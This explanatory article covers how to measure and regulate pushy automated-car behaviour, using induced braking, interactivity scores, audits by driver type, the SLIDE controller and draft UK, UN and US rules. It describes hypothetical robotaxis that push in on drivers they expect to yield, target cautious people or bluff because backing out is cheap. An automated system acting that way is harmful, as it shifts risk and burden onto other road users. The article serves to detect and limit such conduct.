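Measuring how pushy a car is requires data on encounters that end without a crash, because crash counts leave out any merge where someone brakes in time. If a company improves its model of how people respond and uses it to push in more often, its crashes may even fall while the number of people it makes brake rises. An opinion piece in Streetsblog similarly complains that crash statistics leave out robotaxis blocking bike lanes or emergency crews.

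### Measuring a single encounter

Traffic engineers have several measures for pushiness. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. When one car is following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 20-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second gives 4 seconds. Post-encroachment time is the number of seconds between one road user leaving a spot and the next reaching it. Deceleration, in metres per second squared, is how hard the other driver brakes.

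Any of these measures can mislead on its own. If a car squeezes in 3 metres ahead of a driver at exactly her speed, the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. Post-encroachment time can look comfortable because the other person gave way. Suppose a robotaxi turns left across an oncoming driver who is 60 metres away at 15 metres per second, and it takes 4 seconds to clear her path. If she kept her speed, she would reach the spot just as the robotaxi left it, for a post-encroachment time of zero. If she instead brakes at 1.5 m/s², she gets there about 1.5 seconds later, so the recorded post-encroachment time is 1.5 seconds.

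A human driver's deceleration comes closest to measuring the burden the automated car puts on her, but she may be braking for something else. The useful measure is therefore induced deceleration, which is how hard she braked minus how hard she would have braked if the automated car had behaved differently.

### What would she have done otherwise?

In the earlier motorway merge, the driver is travelling at 30 m/s when the car moves in 20 metres ahead of her at 25 m/s. Suppose she brakes at 3 m/s² 1.5 seconds later. The lane ahead was otherwise empty, so she wouldn't have braked if the car had stayed in its own lane.

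| Measure | With the merge | If the car had stayed in its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Time to collision when she starts to brake | 2.5 s | No collision course |
| Least braking that avoids a crash | 1 m/s² | 0 |
| Her braking | 3 m/s² | 0 |

The merge induced 3 m/s² of braking. If a lorry farther ahead would have made her brake at 2 m/s² anyway, the merge would have induced only 1 m/s².

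She braked at 3 m/s², three times the minimum needed to avoid a crash, and kept a gap of about 8 metres. The company might object that she braked harder than she had to, but at 1 m/s² the gap would have shrunk to nothing by the time the speeds matched. Both figures are worth recording, because her actual braking shows how the merge affected her, while the minimum shows how much braking the merge required of any driver behind the car.

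Nobody can observe the last column of the table, so somebody has to estimate it. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, which Ekaterina Tolstaya wrote with five researchers at Waymo in 2021, does this with a model that makes two predictions. One is the range of paths the other driver might take given the car's plan, and the other is the range without knowing that plan. The measure of influence is how far apart the two are, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

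D = Σ p(h | r) log [p(h | r) / p(h)],

where h is a path the driver might take, r is the car's plan, and the sum runs over all her possible paths. If the plan makes no difference to the prediction, D is zero. Averaging D over all the plans the car might follow gives an "interactivity score" for the pair. When the researchers looked through recordings for high scores, they found scenes such as one car giving way to another in a turn.

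D measures how much the prediction changes, but not whether the change is good for her. Suppose the model gives her a 50% chance of braking when it isn't given the car's plan, 90% if the car merges ahead and 10% if it hangs back. D is 0.53 bits for both plans, although merging ahead will probably make her brake and hanging back will probably spare her from braking.

The baseline is also an average over what cars usually do. If the training data came from roads where cars merge ahead nine times out of ten, the baseline probability that she brakes would already be 82%. The same merge would then score only 0.04 bits, so a habitually pushy fleet could appear to hardly influence anyone.

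Tolstaya and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish correlation from causation. In one of their examples, two cars in parallel lanes slow down together and appear to influence each other, but both are reacting to a traffic light.

Sagheb and colleagues cite two other kinds of comparison. One removes the robot from the scene to see whether the person's behaviour changes, and the other measures how far she departs from her normal behaviour. They object that not every departure is meaningful, so they count only changes that benefit the robot. This works for designing a planner, but a regulator should probably measure all the braking first, then ask who benefited.

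All of these methods need a model of what the other driver would have done otherwise, and errors in that model can understate or overstate how pushy the car is. If many drivers in the recordings slow down near slip roads anyway, the model may predict some braking from a driver who would have kept her speed, and the car will look less pushy than it is. Merging drivers also tend to hang back from people who look unwilling to yield, so the model may learn that people keep their speed whenever a car hangs back. The model would then attribute to the merge some braking that would have happened anyway.

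A company could run an experiment instead of relying on the model. In one of every hundred merges the planner chooses, the software could make the car wait, unless waiting would be dangerous. Engineers would then compare how hard other drivers braked in the two groups. If they braked at an average of 0.9 m/s² when the car merged and 0.2 m/s² when it waited, the merges caused an average of 0.7 m/s² of extra braking. The experiment wouldn't show what any particular driver would have done, but it would give a reliable figure for the fleet, and passengers would only occasionally lose a few seconds.

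### An audit by driver type

The same measurements could show whether a fleet treats cautious people worse than bold ones. Auditors would first sort drivers by how they behaved before the automated car was close enough to affect them, such as how much room they left and how early they braked for others. If auditors instead sorted drivers by how they responded to the car, anyone it successfully pushed would count as cautious.

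Next, the auditors should compare how often the car went first with each group, both across all encounters and across encounters matched by speed, gap size and traffic. In this invented example, two fleets look identical until the auditors match the encounters.

| How often the car goes first | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious drivers, all encounters | 70% | 70% |
| Bold drivers, all encounters | 30% | 30% |
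| Cautious drivers, matched encounters | 52% | 68% |
| Bold drivers, matched encounters | 48% | 32% |

Fleet A mostly selects long gaps, and cautious drivers leave more of them. Fleet B selects cautious drivers more often even when the gap is the same. With 1,000 matched encounters in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of 4 percentage points, so Fleet A may not be selecting drivers for their caution at all. Chance can't plausibly explain Fleet B's difference of 36 points. But cautious drivers do most of the yielding to both fleets, so a company shouldn't be able to pass the audit on the matched figures alone.

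The audit would also have to compare how much braking the car requires from each group. The least braking that would avoid a crash, calculated with the same reaction time for everyone, is a better measure than actual braking, because cautious drivers may brake harder for an identical merge. That difference would make a fleet that treats everyone alike look biased. Auditors would also need to compare the car with human drivers in the same places, because a car that forces its way in front of everybody would pass a test of equal treatment.

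A regulator with access to the planner could run a simpler test in simulation. It would run the planner twice on the same scene, with the same speeds and gap, and change only how the other driver had behaved a few seconds earlier. If the car waits when she has been driving boldly but goes ahead when she has been careful, it is targeting her because she is cautious. The other driver should be equally attentive in both versions, since a car has a good reason to wait for someone who isn't looking.

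An outsider would need these records to carry out the full audit:

- the paths of the car and everyone near it, from about ten seconds before each encounter to ten seconds after
- encounters in which the car waited, as well as those in which it went first
- the software version and any driving profile in use
- the plans the car considered and the responses it predicted, if the audit is to show why it went.

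Companies already collect much of this data. Tolstaya and colleagues trained their model on 19 million recorded scenes, which tracked the positions of surrounding vehicles five times a second. Waymo's Open Motion Dataset gives researchers some short recorded scenes with the paths of surrounding road users, but an audit would need a full set of encounters for each software version. Researchers with a camera above a junction could measure gaps and braking without a company's help, but they would see only a few seconds of each person's driving and none of the car's predictions.

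Companies have a fair reason not to publish all their raw recordings, because these show where people were and when. An independent auditor could analyse the recordings on each company's premises and publish only the totals.

### Influence with a way out

A limit inside the planner could prevent some of the pushiness that an audit would find only afterward. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) presents SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments), a robot controller that may influence people only while it has a safe fallback.

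SLIDE treats the encounter as a game. The robot tries to reach a target without a collision, while an imaginary opponent controls the human's movements and tries to make the robot fail. Let x be the present state. The number g(x) is above zero if there is a collision, and l(x) is zero or below if the robot has reached its target. The value of the state is

V(x) = max{g(x), min{l(x), minᵣ maxₕ V(x′)}},

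where r is the robot's next movement, h is the human's and x′ is the state that follows. The innermost part means that the robot picks the movement with the lowest value, on the assumption that the opponent will answer with the one that raises it most. Reaching the target can bring the value down to zero or below, but any collision on the way keeps it above zero. So if V(x) is zero or below, the robot can reach its target without a collision, whatever the opponent does.

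If the opponent could move the human in any way physically possible, the robot would have to stay back most of the time. SLIDE limits the opponent to movements that a prediction model considers plausible given the robot's plan. Tolstaya's group built this kind of model, which can predict that a person will give way. The state also includes the robot's current predictions, so the robot can account for how they will change as it watches the person. A car with this design could edge towards a driver's lane as long as it could still get out safely, whatever she might plausibly do.

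SLIDE has not been shown to work in traffic. Pandya and colleagues tested it in a simulation where a robot's arm and a human's arm reached for two mugs and two bottles on a table. The simulated human wanted a different kind of object from the robot, and usually switched if the robot seemed to be after the same kind. Each controller had 1,000 trials and failed a trial if the robot collided or didn't reach an object within 15 seconds.

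| Controller | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Hand-tuned safety rule | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Assumes the human might do anything | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predicts the human, but ignores the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was 24% faster than the next-fastest controller. It had five more collisions than the most cautious one, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also tested SLIDE with simulated people unlike those in its training data. It collided in 1.8% of trials with a simulated person who never switched objects, and in 3.8% with one who always went for whichever object the robot seemed to be going for.

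These results support the idea that a robot can use its influence without becoming much more dangerous. They also show that the fallback doesn't guarantee safety, since a neural network only approximates V and a person may do something the prediction model treated as implausible. Nineteen collisions in 1,000 encounters would be intolerable on a motorway. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the most cautious controller when the predictions turn out to be poor, and checking the learned values more rigorously.

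Even a perfect fallback would prevent only collisions. In one trial, SLIDE reached for a bottle that the human wanted, and the human took a mug instead. The robot's calculation did not count this as a loss. A car that could always back out safely could still make the same commuter brake every morning, and being able to back out easily also makes bluffing less risky. A fallback therefore needs to be combined with a penalty for burdening other people, such as a courtesy term.

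### What regulators ask for

Britain plans to judge automated cars partly by how they behave. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must consider a Statement of Safety Principles when deciding whether a car can drive itself safely and legally, and when assessing the fleet's performance each year. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out a draft of the statement for public comment. The draft would require cars to be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

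National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists the ten draft principles. Among other things, cars should follow the Highway Code, behave in ways that other people understand, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". If cautious drivers count as a group, that last requirement would support an audit by driver type, though only of risk, not delay.

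None of the principles mentions making other people brake, but the Highway Code does. Under Rule 133, drivers changing lanes should make sure they won't force another road user to change course or speed. Read literally, this rules out our motorway merge. Rule 134 recommends merging in turn when traffic is moving very slowly, so the code already distinguishes our merge from politely joining a queue.

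Enforcement is the harder problem. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, point out that the draft doesn't expressly deal with data collection or monitoring. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), the trade association techUK supports basing the principles on behaviour instead of numerical targets, and wants regulators to apply them flexibly. Flexibility makes sense because the same gap can be courteous in a queue and dangerous at speed. But without numbers, a company and a regulator could argue indefinitely about whether a merge was careful.

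Driving examiners could help settle such arguments. According to the Department for Transport, British agencies have already adapted the examiners' assessment framework for automated cars, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a benchmark based on the skill needed to enter examiner training. Examiners could drive a robotaxi's usual routes while researchers recorded how much the examiners made other drivers brake. The regulator could then expect the robotaxi to cause no more braking than that under similar conditions. Parliament still has to approve the final Statement, and the government could set out a method like this in guidance.

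Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar benchmark in UN rules adopted in June 2026, which require automated cars to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must demonstrate this with a safety case, a documented argument backed by tests, but the rules set no fixed performance figures.

An older UN rule does contain a figure for induced braking. Regulation 79 covers steering systems, including driver assistance that changes lanes at the driver's command. The system may not start a lane change if a vehicle approaching in the target lane would have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second's travel behind. The calculation assumes that braking starts 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre does. For the speeds in our merge, the smallest permitted gap is

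5 × 0.4 + 5²/(2 × 3) + 25 × 1 ≈ 31 metres,

so a car with only 20 metres would have to wait. This shows that regulators can put a number on how much braking a lane change may demand. But a car could stay within the limit and still make people brake at 2.9 m/s² all day, or do so only to drivers it expects to yield.

A newer amendment to the UN's rules for automated lane-keeping systems is less specific. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) reports that the system may make ordinary lane changes only on roads where it can judge and cope with the speed of an approaching vehicle.

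The United States is at an earlier stage. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the federal government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Two weeks later, NHTSA said it was accelerating work on the first national performance standards. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes the main step as a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for those standards. Binding standards may therefore be years away.

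Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) quotes a recent NHTSA letter warning developers about driverless cars that enter emergency scenes and block ambulances, which is a different failing from pushiness. In June, the agency withdrew its proposal for a voluntary evaluation and transparency programme, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). That programme might have given regulators a way to obtain data on induced braking. The new consortium could collect that data instead, but if it gathers mainly crash data, the standards probably won't cover pushiness either.

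Regulators don't appear to have written any rule specifically about selectable driving profiles such as Tesla's Mad Max. The UN regulation on driver-assistance systems makes the driver responsible for controlling the car at all times. That gives the owner a reason to supervise it, but he may not notice how hard the people behind him brake. A simple rule would hold every profile to the same limit on induced braking, and regulators could check it by testing the most assertive profile. Mad Max could still change lanes more often than Chill when there was room, but it couldn't save its owner time by making other drivers brake beyond that limit.
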